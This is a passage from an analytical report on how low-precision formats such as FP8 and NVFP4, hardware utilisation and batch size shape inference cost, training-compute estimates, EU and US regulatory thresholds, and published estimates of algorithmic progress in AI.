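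The choice of baseline can also create an apparent speedup. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026), Llama 3 70B ran 34% to 36% faster on B200s in FP8 than in FP16, an older 16-bit format. But it ran faster in BF16 than in either, although BF16 and FP16 have the same peak speed on this chip. A comparison with FP16 alone would show a speedup of about 1.35x from FP8 that BF16 users would not get.

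### Memory for larger batches

Lower precision also lets a chip serve more conversations at once, a benefit that a comparison at equal batch size leaves out. The weights and the stored context share the chip's memory, so shrinking either makes room for more conversations. Chung and colleagues found that a B200 running Qwen 3 32B could serve 512 conversations at once when the model wrote ordinary chat answers averaging 627 tokens, but only 128 when it reasoned through science problems and wrote about 7,000 tokens per answer.

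The effect is largest when the weights nearly fill the memory. GPT-OSS 120B could serve 64 conversations at once on a single H100 and 2,048 on two. Doubling the memory multiplied the batch size by 32 because almost all of the second chip's memory was available for stored context. Shrinking the weights also frees memory for context, though each further reduction frees less. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), eight B300s can store 11.7 million tokens of context when the Beam model's weights are in BF16, 17.3 million in FP8 and 19.1 million in NVFP4.

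*ReQAT* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much saving memory contributes to the speedup from NVFP4. The test used 4-bit weights, context and arithmetic on a single B200, which handled 1,000 requests with 512-token prompts, up to 256 at once. NVFP4 raised throughput by a factor of up to 3.13 over BF16. The speedup was only 1.8 to 1.9 with answers of about 2,000 tokens, when both versions could fit a full batch in memory.

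A calculation for their main model, R1-Qwen-14B, shows when memory runs out. The model has 48 layers, each storing 2,048 values per token, which comes to about 0.2 megabytes per token in BF16. The table gives the memory for weights and stored context when 256 conversations have all reached their full length.

| Answer length, tokens | BF16 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 157 GB | 46 GB |
| 8,192 | 466 GB | 133 GB |
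| 16,384 | 878 GB | 249 GB |

The B200 in the test had 180 gigabytes of memory. With conversations of 8,192 tokens, only about 89 fit in memory in BF16, while all 256 fit in NVFP4. At 16,384 tokens, the 256 conversations no longer fit in NVFP4 either, and Lee and colleagues found that the speedup levelled off at that length.

If the speedup at equal batch size stayed at 1.8 to 1.9 for longer answers, larger batches would account for the remaining factor of about 1.7. This split is rough, because longer answers also require reading more stored context for each new token, which favours NVFP4 even at the same batch size.

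Lee and colleagues attribute the factor of 1.8 to 1.9 mainly to faster 4-bit arithmetic, but memory traffic may explain it equally well. When 256 conversations are each halfway through a 2,048-token answer, their stored context takes up about 77 gigabytes in BF16. The B200 takes about 13 milliseconds per step to read this context and the weights, but only about 3 milliseconds to do the matrix arithmetic. In NVFP4, the reading takes about 4 milliseconds, so smaller data alone could make this step about three times as fast.

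The throughput figures also need a correction for quality. Converting R1-Qwen-14B directly to NVFP4 reduced its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 56.8% to 50.1%. ReQAT, the training method that Lee and colleagues propose, avoided this loss by training the model further with simulated rounding. The resulting model had a speedup of 3.05 and scored 65.6%, about the same as a BF16 model after similar extra training. The two models also wrote answers of similar length, so longer answers did not offset the gain in tokens per second. The method did not close the gap on a smaller model, R1-Llama-8B, where the NVFP4 version scored 41.9% and the BF16 version 48.8%.

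Accuracy losses vary between tests as well as between models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared BF16 and NVFP4 versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 questions from each of two tests. The NVFP4 version scored 3.8 percentage points lower on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 1.3 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The MMLU difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

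### Latency, throughput and cost per token

"Faster" can mean three things in inference. *Latency* is how long a user waits for the first token and then for each later one. *Throughput* is the number of tokens per second that a chip produces across all users. *Cost per token* is the hourly price of the chips divided by the number of tokens they produce in an hour.

In the idealised H100 example, a BF16 model has a latency of 4.8 milliseconds per token at a batch size of 1 or 64, but throughput rises from about 210 to 13,400 tokens per second. If the chip costs 3 dollars an hour, a million tokens cost 4 dollars at a batch size of 1 and 6 cents at 64. Switching to 4-bit weights improves latency, throughput and cost fourfold at either batch size. In practice, latency rises with batch size, so a provider has to trade each user's speed against cost.

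Benchmarks therefore often compare formats at a fixed speed per user, and the result can depend heavily on the speed chosen. Suppose a service must generate 250 tokens per second for each user, or one token every 4 milliseconds. The BF16 model in the example can't meet this target on one H100 at any batch size, while the version with 4-bit weights could in theory serve 247 users. At 200 tokens per second, each version could serve about 309 users, so 4-bit weights would not increase throughput.

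InferenceX, a benchmark run by SemiAnalysis rather than a chip maker, compares chips and formats across a range of speeds per user. One of its comparisons, *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, includes results for INT4 and NVFP4 on the same chip, the B200. At 40 tokens per second for each user, a million tokens from the language model Kimi cost 39.7 cents with INT4 and 15.4 cents with NVFP4. Across the range of speeds, NVFP4 was 2.45 to 2.74 times cheaper. The chip's price is the same for both formats, so throughput rose by the same factor.

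Both formats store weights in 4 bits, so weight size can't explain the difference. With INT4, the arithmetic here is still done in 16 bits, while NVFP4 also allows 4-bit arithmetic, which has four times the peak throughput on this chip. The requests had prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, so much of the arithmetic went into processing prompts, where higher peak throughput helps most. Differences in how well the software was tuned for each format may also have contributed.

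SemiAnalysis also tested Kimi in INT4 on the older H200. At speeds of 30 to 90 tokens per second per user, the B200 with NVFP4 was 2.71 to 2.95 times cheaper than the H200. This implies that the H200 cost between 42 and 45 cents per million tokens at 40 tokens per second, so moving to the B200 without changing the format would have saved 5% to 13%. Most of the saving came from NVFP4, but the H200 has no circuits for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, so a provider needed the new chip to get the full saving.

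The developers of Beam report even larger gains on the B300, whose 4-bit peak is about six times its 16-bit peak. At 50 tokens per second per user, NVFP4 on four chips delivered 6.0 times the throughput per chip of BF16 on eight, and at 100 it delivered 4.2 times. For FP8 on four chips, the gains were 1.6 and 1.4 times. Part of the gain comes from using fewer chips, which reduces communication. Moving NVFP4 from eight chips to four raised its throughput per chip by about 43% at the lower speed and 20% at the higher one, so with eight chips for both formats, NVFP4 would be about 4.2 and 3.5 times as fast as BF16. Changing the format can cut the cost of a token severalfold without reducing the operation count, which makes it harder to use falling token prices as evidence of algorithmic progress.

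## How is low precision entered when compute and utilisation are reported?

When a developer doesn't publish the number of operations in a training run, outsiders can estimate it in two ways. They can count from the size of the model and its training data:

**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Or they can work backwards from the hardware:

**operations = number of chips × running time × peak throughput × utilisation**

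The number format determines the peak throughput used in the hardware method, and analysts can easily pick the wrong peak. The counting method does not use the number format.

The choice can have legal consequences in the European Union. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared them in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the EU presumes that a model above 10²³ operations is a general-purpose model. Above 10²⁵, it also presumes that the model carries systemic risk, and the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office.

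Counting operations works well for a dense model, where every parameter is used to process every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, the analyst has to include only the parameters active for each token, and unusual designs can cause even the developer's own software to miscount. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, describe a model that compressed each token from 2,048 values to 512 before passing it to the experts. NVIDIA's training library Megatron-LM counted operations as if the experts worked on all 2,048, and overstated the run's total about threefold.

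The hardware method avoids that problem but requires a utilisation figure, which outsiders usually have to guess. A guess of 40% may be far too high. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, consider 35% to 50% healthy, but a review of the company's internal clusters found an average of about 20%. A research group's 608 jobs on H100s averaged 25%, and the largest jobs, on 5,888 chips, averaged 14%.

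### Choosing the peak

Take the FP8 run from the worked example at the start, which used 1,000 H100s for 19.4 hours and performed 4 × 10²² operations. An analyst who knows only the chips and the hours, and assumes a utilisation of 40%, could arrive at any of these estimates:

| Peak used | Trillion operations per second | Estimated operations | Estimate / true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 990 | 2.8 × 10²² | 0.7 |
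| FP8 | 1,979 | 5.5 × 10²² | 1.4 |
| FP8 with sparsity | 3,958 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 |

Switching from the BF16 peak to the FP8 peak while keeping utilisation at 40% doubles the compute estimate for the same run. The utilisation should change with the peak, because the run reached 29% of the FP8 peak, or equivalently 58% of the BF16 peak. Either pair of numbers gives the right estimate. The 40% figure is typical of well-run BF16 training but doesn't match this run's utilisation against either peak.

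The last row is an error, because ordinary training uses dense matrices and gets no benefit from the sparsity feature. The error is easy to make when a datasheet lists the sparse figures first, and here it would push the model over the EU's 10²³ threshold.

A better approach for an FP8 run is to estimate the BF16 throughput and multiply it by the speedup FP8 usually delivers, which is 1.2 to 1.5. The estimate then becomes 3.3 to 4.1 × 10²², which includes the true value. If the analyst doesn't know the format, this adds uncertainty of up to a factor of 1.5, which is smaller than the uncertainty about utilisation.

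### Why utilisation falls when training gets faster

NVIDIA's tests of Llama 3 8B on the GB200 show that a utilisation figure can mislead when it is reported without the peak used to calculate it. Each chip performed 1,165 trillion operations per second in BF16, 1,547 trillion in FP8 and 1,850 trillion in NVFP4.

Pedersen and colleagues calculate the GB200's 16-bit peak from its design. Its 148 processing cores can each perform 8,192 operations per clock cycle and run at up to 2,062 million cycles per second, which gives 2,500 trillion operations per second. They put the theoretical speedup over BF16 at 2 times for FP8 and 4 times for NVFP4, which implies peaks of about 5,000 and 10,000 trillion operations per second.

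| Format | Throughput, trillion per second | Utilisation of the format's own peak | Utilisation of the BF16 peak | Utilisation of the effective peak (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,165 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| FP8 | 1,547 | 31% | 62% | 38% |
| NVFP4 | 1,850 | 19% | 74% | 34% |

Utilisation, measured against each format's own peak, falls from 47% to 19% while training becomes 1.59 times as fast. Ranking the three runs by this number would put the slowest first and the fastest last.

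CCL-Bench always divides by the BF16 peak. This puts all three in the right order, since the denominator is the same, but the result is no longer a share of the hardware's maximum and can exceed 100%. The small model that Panferov and colleagues trained on an RTX 5090 had a utilisation of 92% in BF16 and ran 1.85 times as fast in NVFP4. By this convention, its utilisation in NVFP4 would be about 170%.

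The last column uses a compromise from Pedersen and colleagues. Real low-precision runs mix formats, so they define an *effective peak* for the mixture:

**effective peak = total operations / sum over formats of (operations in the format / peak of the format)**

The denominator is the shortest time in which the chip could do all the arithmetic, with each part running at its format's peak. The effective peak is therefore the harmonic mean of the formats' peaks, weighted by their shares of the operations, and slow formats lower it considerably. If 80% of the operations are in NVFP4 and 20% in BF16, the two parts take equally long at peak speed, and the effective peak is 6,250 trillion operations per second instead of the 10,000 for NVFP4 alone.

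For NVIDIA's runs, the share of operations in each precision has to be estimated from the layers that stayed in BF16. If attention and the output layer also ran in BF16, the dimensions of Llama 3 8B imply that about 71% of operations in the NVFP4 run used NVFP4 and about 76% of operations in the FP8 run used FP8. The effective peak is then about 5,400 trillion operations per second for the NVFP4 run and 4,000 trillion for the FP8 run, only 2.1 and 1.6 times the BF16 peak.

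On this estimate, about half of the apparent drop in utilisation from BF16 to NVFP4 comes from arithmetic that was not done in four bits. The rest comes from the causes covered earlier, such as conversion and memory traffic. Since only part of the arithmetic used four bits, this run could not have had a nominal speedup of 4. For the mix of precisions it used, the nominal speedup was 2.1 and the delivered speedup was 1.59.

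### Reading utilisation from the chip

All these figures start from an operation count supplied by the training software. Pedersen and colleagues propose a metric that does without one. They call it Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU) and calculate it from two readings that NVIDIA's chips already provide:

**OFU = share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are working × (actual clock speed / maximum clock speed)**

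The second factor is included because a chip's specified peak assumes its maximum clock speed, but a chip under heavy load slows down to limit its power draw and temperature. When Pedersen and colleagues ran one large BF16 multiplication continuously on an H100, the clock averaged 1,352 megahertz. The matrix units' maximum is 1,830 megahertz, so OFU would have been 74% even if they had worked in every cycle.

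OFU needs no adjustment for the number format. The matrix units complete twice as many operations per cycle in FP8 as in BF16, but a working cycle counts the same in both formats. Adding up the working cycles across formats amounts to dividing by the effective peak, so OFU should match conventional utilisation (MFU) if MFU also uses the effective peak.

In controlled tests, OFU nearly matched the true utilisation. Pedersen and colleagues timed 500 matrix multiplications of random sizes for each combination of chip and format, 3,500 in all. The average difference between OFU and the true utilisation ranged from 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points across the combinations, and was at most 1.6 points for FP8 and NVFP4. Most of the error on the H100 came from padding unfilled tiles. Correcting for padding reduced the average error to at most 1.2 points on either chip.

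OFU and MFU agreed much less closely across the 608 real training jobs, with a correlation of 0.53 and an average difference of 6.2 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a correlation of 0.78, but this leaves out 82 jobs whose operations the training software had miscounted. The miscounts were errors in MFU. The threefold overcount described above had produced a reported MFU of 54%, while OFU was 26%. Fixing the count lowered MFU to 18%, which still left a gap of 7 points. Some of the disagreement may also come from dividing every job's throughput by the BF16 peak, because a job that used FP8 would then show a higher MFU than OFU even if both were measured perfectly.

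The best test of mixed precision is a long training run on 6,144 GB200s, which combined BF16, FP8 and NVFP4. For this run, Pedersen and colleagues did use the effective peak. OFU and MFU agreed to within one percentage point on average over 711 hours, and their averages for each of the run's 174 jobs had a correlation of 0.977.

During that run, engineers sometimes switched everything to BF16 for debugging. Throughput stayed roughly the same, but both measures of utilisation rose because the same throughput is a larger share of BF16's lower peak. Someone watching only utilisation would have concluded that the switch had made training more efficient. Taken at face value, the steady throughput means that low precision was giving this run almost no extra speed. Debugging periods may differ from normal training in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison of formats, but it does come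 from a production run on thousands of chips.

OFU also counts repeated work, which MFU excludes by definition. For a model that generates images and video, the training software reported an MFU of 26%, while OFU was 34% because the program was recomputing intermediate results to save memory. The 26% was the correct MFU, although Pedersen and colleagues treat the omission of repeated work as a mistake in the software's formula. Including that work raised the software's figure to 33%. A program could raise its OFU by repeating more work without finishing any sooner.

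An OFU reading could replace the guessed utilisation in the hardware method if the analyst made two corrections. The first is to remove padding and repeated work. The second is to calculate the effective peak, which requires knowing what share of the operations ran in each format. This is trivial for a run entirely in BF16 or entirely in FP8, but the counters that make up OFU don't provide the shares for a mixed run.

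### How much is a low-precision operation worth?

The EU's thresholds count operations regardless of speed, so an operation in FP4 counts as much as one in BF16. Switching to FP8 to finish the same training run sooner leaves a model just as close to the threshold, but using the faster format to do more training in the same chip-hours brings it closer.

US export controls apply to chips, and they do weight operations by format. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines a score called *total processing performance*:

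**score = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the inputs**

The peak must be for dense matrices, which rules out the sparsity error. If the two inputs to a multiplication have different lengths, the longer one counts, so multiplying 4-bit weights by 16-bit values is a 16-bit operation. If the chip supports several formats, the highest score applies. A score of 4,800 is enough on its own to bring a data-centre chip under the controls. A chip can reach it with 300 trillion operations per second in 16 bits or 600 trillion in 8 bits. The controls also cover data-centre chips that score 1,600 or more if the score is high enough relative to the chip's area.

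The H100 scores about 15,800 in both BF16 and FP8, because its peak doubles when the number of bits halves. The GB200 scores 40,000 in 16, 8 or 4 bits. By the peaks given earlier, Rubin scores 64,000 in 16 bits but 140,000 in 8 or 4 bits, and the higher score counts. That score is almost nine times the H100's, although Rubin's 16-bit peak is only four times as high. Rubin's memory bandwidth, at the reduced figure of 19.2 terabytes per second, is 5.7 times the H100's.

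*GATE* (2025), a model by the research organisation Epoch AI of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses a steeper weighting. It assumes that the energy for an operation rises with the square of the bit length. To estimate how efficient chips could ever become, it starts from a limit of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4-bit precision, taken from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). A 16-bit operation would need 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, which lowers the limit to about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule.

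The square law has a physical basis. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so doubling the length of both quadruples the work. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) lists the logic gates in common integer multipliers and finds that the gate count grows with the square of the bit length. However, a chip also spends energy on moving data, and the energy for moving a number should grow only in proportion to its length.

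*GATE* does not apply this weighting consistently. Its starting point for hardware efficiency is an H100 at 10¹⁵ operations per second, the chip's 16-bit speed. Its default ceiling, 10²³ operations per year per dollar, is 100,000 times the starting value and is calculated from the 4-bit energy limit. With the 16-bit limit, the ceiling would be about 10²². Up to a factor of 16 in the model's room for better hardware therefore comes from a change of number format, which a forecaster could easily count again as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI estimates that the ceiling is uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction, which is much larger than this inconsistency, but the inconsistency always raises the ceiling.

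The next table compares the conventions with measurements on the GB200. The cost of an operation is its chip time in the measured rows, its weight in the export-control score, and its energy in *GATE*.

| | Cost in 16 bits | Cost in 8 bits | Cost in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain operation count | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Export-control score | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| *GATE* | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Measured, single large multiplications | 1 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
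| Measured, training Llama 3 8B | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Pedersen and colleagues measured single multiplications and found FP8 1.84 times as fast as BF16 and NVFP4 3.4 times as fast. The weights in the export-control score match these ratios quite well, but they are a poor guide to whole training runs, where the time an operation takes is about midway between the score's weight and the plain count. A forecaster who converts a fleet's total score into training speed by assuming that each halving of the bits doubles the speed would expect 4-bit training on the GB200 to be 2.5 times as fast as NVIDIA measured.

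*GATE*'s weights describe energy at a physical limit, so the measured times don't refute them. They would apply to speed only if power limited a chip's speed and nearly all of that power went into multiplication. Current chips are far from this. Halving the bits from BF16 to FP8 doubles the H100's peak speed rather than quadrupling it, and in inference tests by Chung and colleagues, FP8 used between 29% less and 56% more energy per token than BF16.

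Some hardware analysts went further in 2026 and argued that FLOP/s is becoming an inconsistent unit, partly because chips increasingly differ in number format and basic operation. FuriosaAI's RNGD, for example, is built around tensor contractions, a generalisation of matrix multiplication, and they argue that each of its operations accomplishes more per byte of data moved. The operations aren't really different, since a contraction consists of ordinary multiplications and additions that anyone can count. But accomplishing more per byte is a reason to expect higher utilisation, and so a reason not to rank such chips by peak throughput.

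Their point about memory is harder to answer. Groq's chips keep data in fast on-chip memory called SRAM, with a stated bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, compared with about 8 for the B200's main memory. When a model generates text for a few users, a chip like this could be much faster than its peak throughput suggests. Since January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has allowed case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. But the bandwidth limit covers DRAM, the separate memory chips that GPUs use, so a design that relies on SRAM could stay under it however fast its memory is.

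## What do published estimates of algorithmic progress count?

Published estimates put algorithmic progress at roughly 1.7 to 4 times a year, but they measure different things. Hernandez and Brown counted the operations needed to train an image classifier. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the same quantity for language models, and Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to identify which innovations produced the gains. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used the prices that companies charge for running models. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed how fast the dollar cost of training falls.

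| Estimate | What falls over time | Factor per year | Does it count low precision? | Does it count utilisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Operations to train an image classifier, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | No | No |
| Ho and colleagues | Operations to train a language model, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | No | No |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Operations to train a language model, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | No | No |
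| *The Price of Progress* | Price of answering benchmark questions, beyond the hardware trend, 2024–2025 | About 3 | Depends on the hardware trend | Yes |
| Amodei | Dollars to train a model, as of early 2025 | About 4 | Yes, by its wording | Yes |

A forecaster can multiply the operation-based rates by the growth in physical computation, but doing the same with a rate based on prices or dollars can count some improvements twice.

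### Estimates that count operations

Hernandez and Brown trained later image classifiers until they matched AlexNet's accuracy. They then calculated the total training operations by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and the number of passes needed. None of these numbers depends on the chip. The best classifier, EfficientNet, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, which gives the factor of 44. The result is sensitive to the training recipe. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps often raised a model's measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4.

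The factor of 44 leaves out gains from lower precision and better utilisation. This does not distort an estimate of effective compute if the other factor is the number of operations performed, because that number already includes the extra operations a developer gets out of the same chips.

Ho and colleagues did not retrain old models. They collected published results for about 230 language models and fitted an equation to them. In its simplest form, it is

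**loss = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective training tokens)^β**

The effective numbers of parameters and training tokens are the real numbers, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date. The fit therefore estimates how much smaller the model and its training data could be each year for the same loss. Training computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the sum of the two growth rates is the rate at which the computation needed falls. In the preferred version of the equation, it halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

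The fit uses each model's size, training tokens, date and test result. The number format can therefore affect the estimate only if rounding makes the model worse, and utilisation can't affect it at all. Ho and colleagues mention FlashAttention in their introduction as an example of an algorithmic improvement, but their estimate does not count the time it saves. The estimate does count better training data, because the method can't distinguish it from better use of the same data.

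Extrapolating the trend over 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. But Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data, and they warn that some innovations may help only in large runs.

### Multipliers that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues tested this possibility with small language models of 1.6 to 29 million parameters. They compared a modern transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with two older designs. One was a "retro" transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017. The other was an LSTM, a type of network that processes text one token at a time and was common before the transformer. They trained each design at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best results:

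**loss above the minimum = A × C^−α**

C is the number of operations, and the minimum is the loss that would remain no matter how large the training run. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers have similar exponents, so the improvements since 2017 reduce the operations needed by roughly the same factor at every size. The LSTM improves more slowly with extra computation, so it falls further behind as runs get larger.

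The compute multiplier follows from setting the losses of the old and new methods equal. If the old method uses C operations,

**multiplier = constant × C^(1 − α of the old method / α of the new method)**

For the LSTM and the modern transformer, the exponent is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation therefore raises the multiplier by a factor of 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues found a multiplier of 7.9 at a loss of 3.4 above the minimum and 29 at a loss of 2.5. By their fitted curves, the LSTM needs about 100 times as much computation to reach the lower loss, so the formula predicts that the multiplier will rise by a factor of 1.9², or 3.6. The measured multiplier rose by a factor of 3.7.

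They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the size of a notable training run in 2023. At that size, replacing the LSTM with an early transformer improves efficiency by a factor of 352. The shift from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which changed how developers divide computation between model size and training data, contributes another factor of 3.7. All other changes together contribute a factor of 2.6, including mixture-of-experts designs, for which they used an estimate from the literature. The total is about 3,360, and the two gains that depend on scale account for 88% of its logarithm. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the total may be only about 20, less than the factor of 32 that they give for ten years of Moore's law.

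The total is much less certain than the finding that the multiplier grows. The largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curves to about 65,000 times as many operations. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also do better with more tuning at each size, which would shrink the gap.

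Gundlach and colleagues report a 6.5-fold gap between their estimate of 3,360 and the 22,000 from Ho and colleagues. But the Gundlach estimate covers 2012 to 2023, while the Ho estimate starts in 2014. A halving every eight months would give about 90,000 over the full 11 years, widening the gap to nearly 28-fold. The uncertainty in both estimates is large enough to cover most of this gap.

Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on which older method is used as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of transformer with ten times as many operations as last year. Effective compute has grown tenfold measured against a transformer, but 24-fold measured against an LSTM, because an LSTM would need 24 times as much computation to match this year's model as to match last year's. The second figure includes a 2.4-fold gain from "algorithmic progress", even though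 the algorithm did not change. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts transformers, whose multiplier grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to ordinary transformers.

A forecaster who uses a rate based on an old reference method assumes that training runs will keep growing. If they stop growing, part of the measured algorithmic progress stops too. Gains from low precision also depend on scale, since larger dense models gain more from FP8.

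The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes concludes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this kind. A commenter on his post doubted that the method has this problem, because Ho and colleagues' data include many post-2018 models of different dates and sizes, so the fit can in principle separate the effect of time from the effect of scale. In practice, as the commenter conceded, newer models also tend to be larger. Ho and colleagues list this correlation as a limitation, so their data alone can't settle the question.

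### An estimate based on prices

*The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running trained models, not the cost of training them. For each model, the paper multiplies the number of tokens used on a benchmark by the lowest listed price per token. It then estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones, the cost fell by a factor of about 5 to 12 a year on AIME mathematics problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

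Prices also fall when providers accept smaller profits. To limit this effect, *The Price of Progress* looks separately at open-weight models. Any company can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Their cost fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7 on AIME. Adjusting for cheaper hardware reduces these factors to 3.2 and 3.3, and the paper attributes the remaining decline to algorithms.

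The paper defines algorithmic progress in inference as a reduction in the operations needed for a task, but it measures the change in price that remains after adjustments, including one for hardware. That remainder also reflects higher utilisation and larger batches. In SemiAnalysis's tests, switching Kimi from INT4 to NVFP4 more than halved the cost per token without changing the operation count. If providers passed that saving on to customers, it would appear in the remainder as algorithmic progress, except for any part that the hardware adjustment removes.

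*The Price of Progress* makes a small error in this adjustment. It uses Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, so it should divide the price decline by 1.3. Instead, it treats the 30% as a fall in cost and multiplies by 0.7, which is the same as dividing by 1.43. Dividing by 1.3 would leave a factor of about 3.5 on GPQA-Diamond and 3.6 on AIME.

A larger uncertainty is how fast hardware improved in this period. In a newer series, Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar for chips sold since 2023 rose 49% a year overall, with hardly any improvement until mid-2024 and roughly a doubling each year after that. Dividing by 1.49 would leave a factor of about 3.1, and dividing by 2 would leave 2.3. Dividing by 2 probably overcorrects, because providers still use older chips and new ones take time to install. All these values lie well within the adjusted GPQA-Diamond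 figure's 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

The choice of models matters more than the choice of hardware series. Across all open-weight models in the data, the adjusted cost fell by a factor of 1.9 a year on AIME and rose slightly on GPQA-Diamond. The factor of 3 therefore applies to buyers who always pick the cheapest model for the quality they need, not to the typical model. It is still a reasonable choice for a compute multiplier, which compares the best available methods.

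Byrnes accepts the rate of about 3 but attributes most of it to *distillation*, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. A commenter objected that distillation should give a gain only once, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replied that a better large model is also a better teacher, so a small model of fixed size can keep improving. If he is right, cheaper answers depend partly on someone first paying to train a larger model, and the number of operations per answer does not include that training.

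### Entering the same gain twice

These estimates can be combined with hardware trends in one equation:

**effective compute = spending × peak operations per dollar × utilisation × compute multiplier**

The first three factors give the physical computation. At 3 dollars an hour, an H100 offers about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ BF16 operations per dollar at peak throughput. A million dollars therefore buys 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations at peak, or 5.3 × 10²³ at 45% utilisation. With a compute multiplier of 3, the effective compute is 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

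Many discussions use fewer factors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, combines growth of about 1.3 times a year in operations per dollar with growth of about 3 times a year in performance per operation, which it takes from Ho and colleagues. The product is about 3.9 times a year. Leaving out utilisation is harmless if utilisation stays constant, but changing the number format usually lowers it.

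Suppose a developer switches from BF16 to FP8 on the same H100s at the same price, and training becomes 1.3 times as fast with no loss of quality. The next table shows six ways to record this change, with each factor relative to its old value.

| How the forecaster enters the switch | Peak per dollar | Utilisation | Compute multiplier | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 peak, with measured utilisation | 2 | 0.65 | 1 | 1.3 |
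| BF16 peak throughout | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Delivered speedup as an algorithmic gain | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| FP8 peak, utilisation assumed constant | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| FP8 peak, plus delivered speedup as an algorithmic gain | 2 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| FP8 peak, plus nominal speedup as an algorithmic gain | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The first three rows differ in the cause they assign to the gain, but their totals are correct. In the last row, the forecaster multiplies a factor of 2 from the chip's specification by another 2 from a claim that FP8 halves the cost of an operation. This gives 4, about 3.1 times the developer's actual gain of 1.3. Spread over five years, the error would add about 25% a year to the measured trend. Extrapolating that trend would then assume another such switch every five years.

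How a forecaster should account for FP8 depends on how the hardware series treats number formats. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit peak throughput, which excludes the gain from FP8, so a forecaster can add the delivered factor of 1.3 elsewhere. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* counts hardware support for low precision as an improvement in hardware price performance, worth up to a factor of ten. If the hardware series already includes that gain, the forecaster has to lower utilisation rather than add FP8 to the compute multiplier.

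Epoch AI's newer series uses the same score as the US export controls, and an H100 has the same score in BF16 and FP8. Switching to FP8 therefore adds nothing to hardware growth, and the delivered speedup has to be counted elsewhere. The series still doesn't measure real speed, since Epoch AI notes that the performance per dollar of an actual job can differ substantially from estimates based on specifications.

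### Does Amodei's figure count gains twice?

Amodei's compute multipliers measure savings in dollars. A multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach the same score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. The saving may come from a better model design or from "running the model more efficiently on the underlying hardware". He adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect.

He starts from a 2020 paper by his team that put the rate of improvement at about 1.68 times a year. This matches Hernandez and Brown's result, a doubling every 16 months. He writes that progress has probably sped up since then, that the old figure leaves out efficiency and hardware, and that the rate today may be about 4 times a year. He gives no calculation for the newer figure.

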